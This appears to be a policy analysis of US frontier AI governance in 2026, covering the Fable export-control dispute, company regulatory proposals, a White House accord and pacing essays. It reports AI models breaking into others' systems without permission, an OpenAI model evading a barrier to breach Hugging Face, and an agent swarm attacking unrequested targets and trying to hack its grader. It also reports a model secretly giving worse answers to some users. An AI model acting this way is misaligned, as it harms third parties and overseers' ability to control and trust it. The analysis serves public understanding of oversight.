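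Sacks was therefore right that a voluntary scheme could turn into licensing, but stopping the order would not have prevented that. Frazier and Rozenshtein were more accurate in predicting improvised overreach. Still, signing the order earlier might not have helped. If Trump had signed it on May 21 with the same 60-day deadline, officials would have had until July 20 to produce the framework, more than five weeks after the letter to Anthropic.

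Mowshowitz also pointed out that this kind of control delays release without slowing development. While the public waited for GPT-5.6, OpenAI could keep working on its successor. The Anthropic letter affected internal use only because some of the company's employees are foreign. A review designed around misuse by customers does little to reduce risks that arise inside a company before release, including recursive self-improvement.

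### The case against any vetting

Daniel Lyons (2026), who writes for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, had objected a month before the order in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*. He argued that the comparison with medicines fails because a drug's fixed chemical properties limit its risks and let testers measure them, whereas a language model can receive a nearly unlimited range of requests and its developers cannot predict every failure. An official certificate, he said, would offer "at most a false sense of security", and the cost of obtaining it would favor established companies over startups. Lyons preferred to rely on companies' reputations and on lawsuits after harm occurs. He cited Mythos as proof that this approach works, since Anthropic had found the danger and limited access without a government order.

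The Fable dispute supports part of this argument, since thousands of hours of testing, some of it with the government, did not prevent a fight over a jailbreak within days of release. But a test that can't certify a model as safe is still useful if it catches some dangerous models before they go on sale. The Mythos example is also weaker than Lyons suggests, because it shows that one company chose to be careful, and another developer might not. A lawsuit after a major cyberattack would come too late to protect the victims.

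Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) drew the opposite lesson from Mythos and, in a letter to Trump on May 11, praised the reported plan to screen models before release. It said models had become too important to national security to leave to developers' discretion. It wanted the reviews to cover chemical, biological and nuclear dangers as well as cyberattacks. To spare small firms, it suggested applying them only to developers that had spent at least $100 million on computing for frontier training in the past year, or earned at least $500 million a year from AI.

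The group's support came with conditions, and its letter predated the government's action against Anthropic by a month, so it can't be read as an endorsement of that action. The group asked for published test methods and findings, audits by Congress's watchdog and a law to make the system last. It also suggested that officials step aside from a review when their agency is in a legal or contract dispute with the developer. The Pentagon and Anthropic were already in court over the Pentagon's decision to label the company a "supply chain risk". A strict recusal rule might have kept the Pentagon out of the review of Fable, but it could also have excluded the NSA, and with it much of the government's expertise in cyberattacks.

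### The case against this procedure

Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute dislikes FDA-style approval about as much as Lyons does, but in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (2026) he argued that the improvised version might be worse. The FDA has to base its decisions on technical grounds tied to specific risks and stay within limits set by Congress. Anthropic had to negotiate in private, without knowing what standard its model had failed or what would satisfy the government. Londoño's argument is a significant concession from an opponent of licensing, because it means that a proper licensing law could improve on the status quo.

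Mike Sexton of Third Way, a center-left think tank, reached a similar judgment in *Check Before Launch* (2026), although he wants mandatory reviews and thinks a model that fails should stay off the market. He objected that the action against Fable did not result from a systematic evaluation. Another company had taken its concerns to officials who had played no part in the earlier safety tests. GPT-5.5 remained on sale even though, in his view, it had similar abilities. He also complained that the administration never explained why it lifted the controls or what had made Fable safe.

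Sexton's comparison raises the suspicion that the government was punishing Anthropic. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth encouraged that reading when he celebrated the export controls as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw the company out. Mowshowitz, however, took the restrictions on GPT-5.6 as a sign that hostility to Anthropic was not the main motive, though he still expected the company to face more suspicion than its rivals. Conner has a broader worry, that a president could secretly give one party's national committee early access to a new model before an election and deny it to the other, or demand changes to a model's political answers in return for its release. These abuses are hypothetical, but outsiders would struggle to detect them because the process is secret. Conner also accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration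 might have done the same.

Dean Ball, who helped shape the Trump administration's early AI policy, was more sympathetic to the government but no happier with the outcome. In Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking*, he compared the restrictions to a country with no drug regulator suddenly banning a promising medicine after a few patients go to the hospital. Within weeks, he wrote, the system went from "implausibly laissez-faire" to "incomprehensibly strict and risk averse". He thought Anthropic had been naive to rely on the text of the order while fighting the administration in court, and that every frontier developer now needs explicit government approval.

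Ball's second essay, FAI's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on June 26, focused on the missing criteria. He said that nobody knew the requirements for approval and that even the administration did not seem to know them. He had a stake in the subject by then, as Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) had reported eight days earlier that he would lead a new frontier AI policy team at the company. Londoño and Conner, who work for institutes with very different politics, made the same complaint about the criteria.

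Lambert warned that repeated political attacks on the country's leading AI company could undermine investment, and that an American AI industry cannot function if foreigners in the United States cannot work with the best models. He expected organizations everywhere to have models as capable as Fable within a few years, so he thought the government should focus on preparing the country's infrastructure. He also held Anthropic partly responsible because it had spent years comparing AI to nuclear weapons.

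### Who was qualified to judge the jailbreak?

Lambert described a future in which releases are "judged on vibes by an executive branch with minimal technical talent". Ball made this point more precisely. He argued that politicians are reasonably good at deciding what is fair. In his example, from the same month, Anthropic had at first programmed Fable to secretly give worse answers to people doing frontier AI research, and people could object to that without technical testing. The danger of a particular jailbreak, though, is a technical question, and officials had to answer it in a few days with little background and a grudge against the company.

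The government had some specialists. Kessler told Congress that the letter was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and he said that Commerce does such work at CAISI. But Ball, quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Once And Future Fable #5*, said that CAISI had been under a stop-work order for most of the dispute. Both statements could be true if CAISI finished its assessment before the order. Outsiders can't check this unless the government publishes the assessment.

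CAISI is also small for the job. Its budget is $15 million a year, while the Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated that it needs $84 million to carry out the tasks in Trump's AI plan. *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*, from Axios, cited a source familiar with the dispute who thought an agreed scale for the severity of jailbreaks might have made the export controls unnecessary. Such a scale would have taken little work to prepare in advance. Altman was more positive about OpenAI's experience, calling it "a very productive process" but saying there were things to improve next time.

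### Proposed reforms and the secret framework

Most of these critics want Congress to replace the improvised system, but they would give the government different powers. Conner would let a president restrict a model temporarily, provided the government had to disclose the decision, the developer could challenge it in court, and Congress could overrule it. Ball would start from the state transparency laws and the companies' own safety frameworks, with private auditors checking compliance, the government supervising the auditors, and security agencies running their own tests.

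Sexton is open to private auditors but sees a gap in the two bills that would create them, the FRONTIER Act and the draft Great American AI Act. Neither bill requires anyone to decide before release whether a model should go on sale. The FRONTIER Act does require an auditor that finds an imminent catastrophic risk to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours, and the secretary can then suspend the model. Developers would pay the auditors, who might therefore be lenient. Sexton would also raise CAISI's budget to at least $100 million a year.

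In late June, the Supreme Court made it much harder to create an independent federal commission meant to keep politics out of these decisions. It ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president can fire the heads of regulatory agencies at will, except at the Federal Reserve. Congress could still require published criteria, written reasons and appeals, but it probably could not protect the people running an AI regulator from dismissal. Ball sees this as another argument for private auditors.

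In the meantime, developers had to work with a framework that the public could not read. The administration reportedly finished it in early August, roughly on schedule, and declined to publish it. Several senators wrote to ask for details. Conner (2026) reported in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unpublished on October 13. It was unclear which models it covered, who had seen it, and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

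## What rules do the leading AI companies accept, and what do they reject?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the June executive order (Fortune, 2026; Google, 2026). That month, before the administration finished its secret framework, each also published a proposal for what federal law should add. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposed outside testing and a limited government power to block dangerous models. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would make government testing compulsory but let the developer decide whether to release a model. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposed a regulator that the industry would fund and the government would supervise.

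In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg argued in August against delaying releases for review. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026), which compared the five companies this November, still based its summary of Microsoft's position on a plan from 2023. The table uses that summary for Microsoft and the companies' own documents for the others.

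| | Who tests | Can government block a release? | Who audits | What developers disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The developer, then an independent evaluator | Yes, on limited grounds | Independent evaluators, who publish their reviews | Safety framework, test summaries, a risk report every six months; incidents to government within 15 days |
| OpenAI | The developer, then CAISI before release | No | An outside auditor every year, plus assessors certified by CAISI | Safety framework, CAISI's findings and the company's response, incidents |
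| Google | The developer, which vouches for its own tests | Not stated | Professional audit firms every year | Safety framework, incidents; audit reports stay confidential |
| Microsoft (2023) | Outside testers, as part of licensing | Yes, by refusing a license | No separate system | Annual transparency report, advance notice of large training runs |
| Meta | Government, on partly trained models | No | The company's board | No specific duty |

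Suppose outside testers conclude that a finished model, despite its safeguards, could guide an amateur through making a dangerous pathogen. The developer disagrees and wants to release the model.

### Anthropic's limited power to block

Anthropic's plan would cover a developer only if it trains models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The compute threshold is a tenth of California's, but the financial tests exempt most small firms. A startup with few sales and a research budget of $300 million would have no duties under the plan, no matter how dangerous its model was. Anthropic concedes that a threshold based on capabilities may make sense later, as dangerous models become cheaper to train.

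The duties concern biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated research. Developers would test for each risk and publish a summary. Every six months they would also report on overall risk, including from much more dangerous models that they use only internally. An independent evaluator would see the unredacted report, get access to the most capable models, and say in a published review whether it agreed. To stop companies from choosing the most lenient evaluator, the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random.

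Anthropic offers lawmakers a set of options for giving an agency the power to block models. The agency could act if the developer had not published the required documents, if the evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest, or if the evaluator had too little time or access. It could also act if either the developer or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. It could seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer fixed the problem, or, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use. Lawmakers could require the agency to go to court for any of these measures, and could forbid it to act on its own view of the risk.

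In the pathogen case, the evaluator's finding would give the agency grounds to act. If only the government's experts had noticed the danger, an agency under the tightest version of the plan could do nothing. The framework also doesn't make each release wait for an evaluator, who instead reviews the developer's most recent periodic report. It is therefore milder than Amodei's comparison with aircraft certification suggests. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* said in July that he wanted an agency able to block releases from the first day, but the framework would let lawmakers begin with a lighter approach.

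The company published these limits two days before the Commerce Department's letter about Fable and Mythos. The limits would have required officials to name one of the listed failings, hold equally capable rival models to the same standard, and defend the decision in a fast court review. An exception for imminent catastrophes could still have let officials act first and justify the decision afterwards.

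### Why Anthropic moved beyond transparency

In his June essay, Amodei explains the change mainly by what Anthropic knew at the time. In 2023 and 2024, the company thought AI might one day help people make biological weapons or might itself misbehave on a large scale, but it could not tell what form these dangers would take or how best to test for them. A detailed law might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. Transparency laws would at least produce evidence that legislators could use to write narrower rules later. Amodei also says that few policymakers or companies would have accepted anything stronger, so transparency felt like all that was possible.

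He thinks Mythos removed both obstacles by showing that a frontier model could threaten banks, infrastructure and national security. He now wants binding rules, and says governments may need stricter ones if AI becomes more like nuclear material than aircraft. By September he was also calling for developers to pace their work on frontier models.

This account fits the company's earlier statements. In its 2024 letter on SB 1047, Anthropic said that more prescriptive rules might make sense in two or three years, and its framework appeared just under two years later. But Mythos is much better evidence for the cyber risk than for the other three. Amodei writes that biological risks "may soon follow" and that serious autonomy risks may not be far behind. By his earlier standard, that might be a reason to wait before regulating those risks. He answers that Congress can take years to act and that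 current efforts are already at least a year behind the technology.

### OpenAI would test models without a power to stop them

OpenAI wants Congress to override the state transparency laws with a single federal standard that builds on them. It would make CAISI a permanent body with more money, faster hiring and access to classified computers. Once CAISI was ready, the most capable models would have to undergo its tests before public release. CAISI would study their abilities and safeguards and recommend changes, but its role is "not to approve or block deployments". The developer would publish the findings and its response, then decide whether to release the model. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, the developer could release the model without penalty.

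OpenAI's June blueprint addresses whether CAISI should be able to halt a release, although Pielemeier and colleagues write that the company does not address the question. They worked from OpenAI's policy agenda and a later essay, *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action*. That essay still refers readers to the blueprint for the essential elements of a federal framework, so there is little reason to think the company has changed its mind.

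In the pathogen case, the developer could publish CAISI's warning, explain why it disagreed, and release the model the next day. The developer would risk its reputation, and victims could sue, since OpenAI opposes blanket immunity for severe harms. OpenAI would also bar federal agencies from using frontier systems that have not had a recognized safety evaluation, but that rule would not clearly help here because this model would have had one.

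*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, a policy think tank, gives the most detailed critique. Khan examines what each provision of the blueprint would need to work and concludes that the "mandatory" test is "closer to 'advisory'". Khan thinks disclosure and liability are workable for most of the framework. They are weakest for catastrophes, because a lawsuit cannot undo a biological attack. The deadline makes this worse because an overworked CAISI would let more models through untested.

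Khan suggests that a missed deadline could instead lead to a time-limited extension. This seems better than OpenAI's rule. OpenAI's worry about delay is reasonable, because an agency with no deadline could block a model by working slowly, but a single fixed-length extension would give CAISI more time without allowing that.

Many of the blueprint's other provisions depend on definitions and measurements that do not exist yet. OpenAI never defines "severe risk", although its rules on testing, liability and whistleblowers all rely on the term, and researchers have no agreed way to measure loss of control or progress toward recursive self-improvement. Khan points to a 2022 federal law on reporting cyberattacks, which four years later still had no settled definition of a reportable incident. OpenAI wants CAISI to develop the missing measurements with the developers, who would then have considerable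 influence over what counts as dangerous. Khan also questions the plan to certify a network of private assessors, because there are only about five frontier developers and the government could assess them itself.

OpenAI's plan is stricter than Anthropic's in one respect, because the most capable models could not be released until the government had tested them. Anthropic's plan would let the government act on a bad test result but would not require every release to wait for a test. A combination of the two plans would be much closer to how aviation regulators work.

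The two companies have also moved in opposite directions. OpenAI supported licensing in 2023, while Anthropic objected in 2024 to a Californian office that could enforce rules before any harm occurred. OpenAI now writes that no one company should decide the pace of AI, which is in tension with letting each developer overrule CAISI. OpenAI could reply that CAISI's findings would help Congress decide the pace of the whole industry, which is different from approving each model.

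### Google's industry-funded regulator

Google calls its proposed regulator a frontier AI regulatory organization, or FARO. It cites as one example the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that polices American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. AI companies would fund FARO and share its board with independent directors, and a federal agency would oversee it. FARO could pay market salaries, which might solve a problem Khan sees in OpenAI's plan, that CAISI would have to compete with the industry for a small number of experts. But critics suspect the companies' motives, partly because the companies would be funding and helping to run their own regulator.

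Before releasing a significantly new model, a developer would attest to FARO that it had followed its own published safety framework and applied appropriate standards for testing and reducing risk. Professional audit firms would check once a year whether the developer had followed the framework. Once FARO had adopted technical standards, auditors could examine the models themselves. Google would start with a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP and soon replace it with a test of whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. That test leaves out loss of control and automated research, which Anthropic and OpenAI want covered.

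In the pathogen case, a developer that believes its safeguards are good enough could honestly sign the attestation and release the model. Google's paper says that bodies such as FINRA enforce binding rules, but does not say whether FARO could stop a release. It is also unclear how binding the audits would be at first. In *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, Google's president of global affairs calls them "voluntary" (Walker, 2026).

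The public would learn less from the audits Google proposes than from the evaluators Anthropic proposes. Under Google's proposal, companies could fix problems before the auditor finished its report, which would go confidentially to FARO. Google wants to protect intellectual property and keep attackers from learning about security flaws. Those are good reasons to remove some details, but they do not require keeping the whole report secret. Anthropic would let companies redact such details, and the evaluators could say publicly whether the redactions were justified.

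Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published a related proposal for a standards body in July. According to Axios, the body would begin with voluntary reviews before release, which could later become mandatory conditions for selling a model. That would bring Google much closer to accepting a power to block releases. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called the proposal "excellent", and Altman, Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also praised it.

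Google would leave everyday AI products mostly to existing laws, with some amendments. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* argues that this division also helps Google decide which harms lawmakers treat as special AI problems. The criticism also applies partly to OpenAI, because Khan notes that OpenAI's definition of safety leaves out fraud, discrimination and lost jobs. However, a narrow law is easier to administer, and Congress can deal with those harms separately.

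### Microsoft's licensing plan from 2023

Microsoft's old plan is the strictest of the five as written. As Pielemeier and colleagues summarize it, a new regulator would license both the data centers that train powerful models and the models before deployment. Companies would announce large training runs in advance. Operators of critical infrastructure would have "safety brakes" to disconnect an AI system that misbehaved. In the pathogen case, the regulator could refuse the license.

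But the plan is three years old, and Microsoft may no longer support all of it. The comparison cites no newer plan of similar scope. It does quote a complaint by Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, that the current patchwork amounts to "regulation without transparent or complete rules", but this complaint is consistent with support for either licensing or a lighter system. Nadella's praise for Hassabis's proposal suggests that Microsoft would at least accept an industry body that starts with voluntary reviews.

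### Meta's case against review before release

Besides objecting to delay, Zuckerberg argues in Meta's essay that no single AI could serve everyone well because people have conflicting values. He thinks safety depends on many people and companies having powerful AI and keeping one another in check. He reasons that if only one person had superhuman hacking skills, nobody's computers would be safe, but if everyone had them, defenders could find and fix the flaws first. He thinks the most dangerous outcome would be a laboratory training a powerful model and keeping it for itself.

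Instead of a review, he proposes giving the government checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training, and engineers to help use them. Officials could then start protecting critical systems before the model is finished. Of the five companies' plans, this one might give the government its earliest look at a new model, but it would give the government no power over the release. Safety tests on a checkpoint are also limited, because the finished model may be more capable and developers add many of its safeguards late in training.

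Zuckerberg writes that slowing American releases "even by a month" could add significant risk to US leadership. He reasons that competitors copy innovations within months and customers want the best model, so even a two-month lead is valuable. But holding back a release, as the government did with GPT-5.6, does not stop development. During a long wait, a company could lose customers and revenue, and foreign models could gain users, without the company's technical lead shrinking by the same amount. Zuckerberg also concedes that when the US lead is longer than a few months, taking more time may be safer. His argument is therefore more persuasive against a rigid waiting period for every model than against any review at all.

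He wants laboratories to keep reducing biological risks and governments to control dangerous materials, but he would change the overall strategy only if harmful examples began to appear. That position is harder to defend for a pathogen that spreads, because the first example could be a disaster. The technology newsletter Platformer objected that he had turned safety into a question of who holds power, when people may not be able to control the AI systems themselves.

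Meta would rely instead on its independent directors, who would approve the criteria for safe releases and review whether each model met them. This limits Zuckerberg's personal authority, and he urges other companies to do something similar. But he acknowledges that Meta is founder-controlled, so it is fair to doubt how firmly its board could resist him.

### Does any plan require a company to be safe enough?

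In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, ARI argued that no existing law or proposal required a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks. A company can write a weak safety framework, publish it, follow it exactly and pass an audit. ARI says that all three leading developers have weakened or worked around their own safety commitments in the past two years, and that no outside standard prevented this.

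The criticism applies to Google's early audits, which compare a company's behavior with its own framework. It also applies to most of OpenAI's plan, which asks companies to explain why any remaining risks are "appropriately managed" without saying who decides whether the explanation is good enough. Anthropic's proposal comes closer to answering the criticism, since an agency could act when an assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. But that power is one option on a list, and the developer or its evaluator would have to make the finding.

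ARI's claim is too broad if it includes bills in Congress. A July draft from the U.S. House of Representatives, *The Frontier Act* (2026), defines an assessment as a licensed outside verifier's review of whether a very large developer's safety framework and practices are adequate to reach acceptable levels of risk. Adequacy is at least the right thing to assess, although reviewing it is weaker than legally requiring it.

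ARI wants the government to have the final say on standards and to do the checking itself until a trustworthy private market develops. This would close the gap, but officials would have to make hard judgments about risks that, as Khan points out, nobody has agreed how to measure. The dispute over Fable showed how badly such judgments can go without published criteria. Anthropic's tightest option avoids the problem by not letting officials judge the risk themselves, but the public then has to rely on the evaluator. Requiring adequate safety may always involve giving somebody that discretion, so it is very important who gets it.

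### The White House accord

On September 29, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the term President Trump now prefers for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Elon Musk of xAI, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft did not sign.

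The accord calls on companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
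4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these groups and makes sure that the company deals with the problems they find.

The wording about hacking followed a series of incidents. Mascellino reports that Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its Claude models entered other organizations' systems without permission, and that OpenAI and Meta had disclosed models reaching beyond their test environments. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the six companies had already adopted several of the recommended practices. These had not always worked, and one OpenAI model had bypassed an internal barrier meant to keep it off the web and then breached the AI company Hugging Face.

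The accord creates no legal duties, so the government cannot use it to punish a company or stop a release, though Trump called it "morally binding". The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, and the text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. In the pathogen case, the outside auditor's concerns would go to a committee of the developer's board, and the developer would still decide what to do.

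The signatories and the White House drew different conclusions from the accord. David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei called the accord only "a start" (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). Zuckerberg also described it as a start (IANS, *Tech giants unite on safeguards for super intelligence*, 2026). His signature was probably the most notable, because his August essay had not mentioned outside audits. Seven weeks later he had agreed to them, but he had not accepted any government power to delay a model.

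## Who supports slowing frontier development, and how much would the proposed limits slow it?

None of the accord's four layers limits how quickly a company may build its next model. Amodei had called for such limits seventeen days earlier, in the first of two essays on pacing, and leaders of three rival laboratories agreed with him the same day. They did not say how much slower development should be. Forecasters have since estimated how much the waiting period he now proposes would slow development, and their central estimates are all under six months.

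### The September essay

In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, Pacing the Frontier, according to the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

In his September 12 essay, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down, recursive self-improvement and the OpenAI incident involving Hugging Face. In that incident, a swarm of AI agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded their work. Some agents sacrificed themselves so that the group could succeed. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that in 6 to 12 months a swarm that was more capable but no better aligned could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

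He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company admits embedded evaluators, who check whether it keeps its safety commitments and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support because it is legally difficult, presumably under competition law.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

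Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, regardless of what its competitors did. The second step would cause most of the slowdown within the United States and its allies, but it did not include a specific figure.

Amodei also explained why he supports a slowdown now but saw little sense in one in 2023. The models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone in a significant way, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can study. He believes that even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent the time on alignment. His later proposals can be judged by whether they would give developers that time.

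### Who agreed, and to what

Musk replied within about an hour that "Dario is right" (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). This was a surprise because he had stayed out of earlier industry calls for a slowdown. But the remark did not commit his company to anything, and Anthropic is a major customer of his data centers (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). Altman went further, agreeing on the need to pace frontier development and saying OpenAI would also give outside evaluators access, but he did not say how fast development should go. Hassabis called the direction correct and said the details "need working through".

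Two months later, Leicht (2026) wrote in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody yet knew what pacing meant or how to carry it out. He finds the idea attractive because society could choose a speed and adjust it, slowing down when AI threatens to overwhelm its institutions. A pause, by contrast, risks having to resume development from a worse position, he thinks. He expects governments to try pacing fairly soon, and fears they will pick a flawed version if nobody has prepared a better one.

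*The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes a looser definition of pacing from the AI safety researcher Daniel Eth, who compares a pause to stepping on the brakes and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine to the car. A company could sincerely accept pacing in this sense and still oppose any limit that slowed it below its current speed. The September 12 endorsements are therefore good evidence that these executives worry about runaway acceleration, but weak evidence that they would accept a particular rule.

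David Sacks responded by daring OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. He said that if they didn't, their calls were "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election stunt. He also promoted the argument that a slowdown would let adversaries catch up. His challenge would leave restraint to the companies, without the outside coordination and legal limits that Amodei wants. That is a fair test of the companies' sincerity, but voluntary restraint has a clear weakness as a safety policy. Amodei later wrote that if a single company defected, it could put the public at risk even if all the others operated safely.

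The political scientist Dave Karpf (2026) doubted self-restraint for a different reason. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, he agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objected to letting the industry decide how fast to go, especially Amodei, whose company was ahead of its competitors at the time.

By early September, Senator Bernie Sanders was already pushing for the government to force a pause and outlaw superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. His position goes much further than that of Amodei, who wants companies to approach superintelligence more slowly. Berkowitz suggested that endorsing a slower pace might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others.

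### Five principles for legislation

Amodei published the second essay on November 30, after the midterm elections had given Democrats control of both houses of Congress from January. It turns the general call into five principles for a law, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out:

1. **Risk assessment.** A company assesses the risks each time it begins to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, and discloses serious incidents.
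2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or organizations they license, test frontier models for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and other national security risks. The government can block a release, internal use or the training itself if the risk to the public is unacceptable.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company has to admit them.
4. **A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.** After training a significantly more capable model, a company waits before using it to improve later models. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days at first, and an agency could extend this substantially.
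5. **Pacing the frontier.** The law moderates how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

The second principle goes well beyond Anthropic's June framework, which let lawmakers bar an agency from acting on its own view of the risk. Amodei now accepts that the government could stop a model before the company finishes training it. He wants a well-defined procedure to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". That phrase fairly describes how Anthropic experienced the withdrawal of Fable.

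Amodei also wants federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed, and he would keep companies liable for harm even when they comply with it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agreed on both points. Some safety advocates doubted that Anthropic would lobby for all this, partly because the company's leaked draft of federal legislation included a broad preemption clause. Amodei replied to one of them on X in early December. According to *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, he admitted that the clause had been too broad and promised that Anthropic would support all five principles.

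A federal law could face a veto whatever the companies say. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that Democrats will try to regulate AI and that the Trump administration will veto whatever they pass. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks some Republicans have seen the consequences of inaction and may cooperate.

Anthropic also announced two delays. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using that model in research to improve later ones. It has also postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November to January to allow time to improve its alignment work and the security of its weights. It said no incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) put the delay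 at six weeks or more. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" given that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

### How much time the measures would buy

The AI Futures Project, a small research group that forecasts AI progress, has a computer model of how AI might speed up its own development. The day after the second essay, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) used this model to estimate the effect of Anthropic's delays and the proposed waiting period. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) applied the same model to a later milestone, artificial superintelligence (ASI). *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) had already estimated the effect of a different measure, a cap on the share of a company's computation used to make models more capable.

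| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60 to 90 day waiting period | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 60 day waiting period | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| 14 day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14 day waiting period | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
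| 14 day waiting period | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 15 percent cap on capabilities research | The "intelligence explosion", when AI rapidly improves itself | About a year |

A waiting period has a limited effect because, as Gould and Bostock explain, the company continues its research with the best model it is already allowed to use, which is only slightly behind the newest. Suppose the newest model lets a company do research three times as fast as its staff could alone, and the model from two months earlier lets it work 2.5 times as fast. The rule then slows the company's research by about a sixth. Later, when models improve faster, the newest might give a 20-fold speedup and the older one a 10-fold speedup, so the same rule would halve the company's speed. These figures are only illustrative, but this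 widening gap is why the estimated delay grows from about two months at the first milestone to as much as five at the second.

The pretraining delay looks tiny by comparison because it happens once and other work continues. Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods with the models they already have, so the new run will probably use better methods. Lifland thinks the model slightly understates this delay. Amodei can still be right that six weeks is a lot to give up commercially, since he was talking about Anthropic's competitive position. The better security could also be worth more than the lost time, because it makes the weights harder to steal.

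All of these numbers are highly uncertain. Lifland's are medians of wide distributions, and he assumes that the waiting period starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to a model, an assumption he calls generous. Amodei's version would cover only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company could still use smaller updates in its research immediately, and many small updates can add up to a large one. But the regulator could also make the wait much longer than 90 days. The 14-day estimates assume that the practice continues throughout the period of rapid progress. If only Anthropic follows it and another laboratory takes the lead, the industry's overall progress might hardly slow.

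The close agreement between Lifland and Gould and Bostock is also less reassuring than it looks, because both used the same model. A model with other assumptions could rank the measures differently. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that better algorithms depend on the computation available for experiments and not on AI labor, which rules out a runaway process driven by software alone. In that model, a waiting period would slow nothing, but slower growth in computing power would proportionally slow growth in the time horizon, the paper's measure of progress, which is the length of the tasks that AI can complete.

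The AI Futures Project sees an advantage in this uncertainty. A rule that restricts research to older models has its largest effect if AI is improving itself very fast, and little effect otherwise. Skeptics of recursive self-improvement might accept such a rule because they would expect it to have little effect on them.

Even with these doubts, the estimates suggest that Amodei's 60 to 90 day wait alone would not gain the extra year or two he wanted. It adds about four months in the only model anyone has applied to it. His fifth principle would have to provide most of the remaining time, or the regulator would have to extend the wait.

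### Capping the computation used for research

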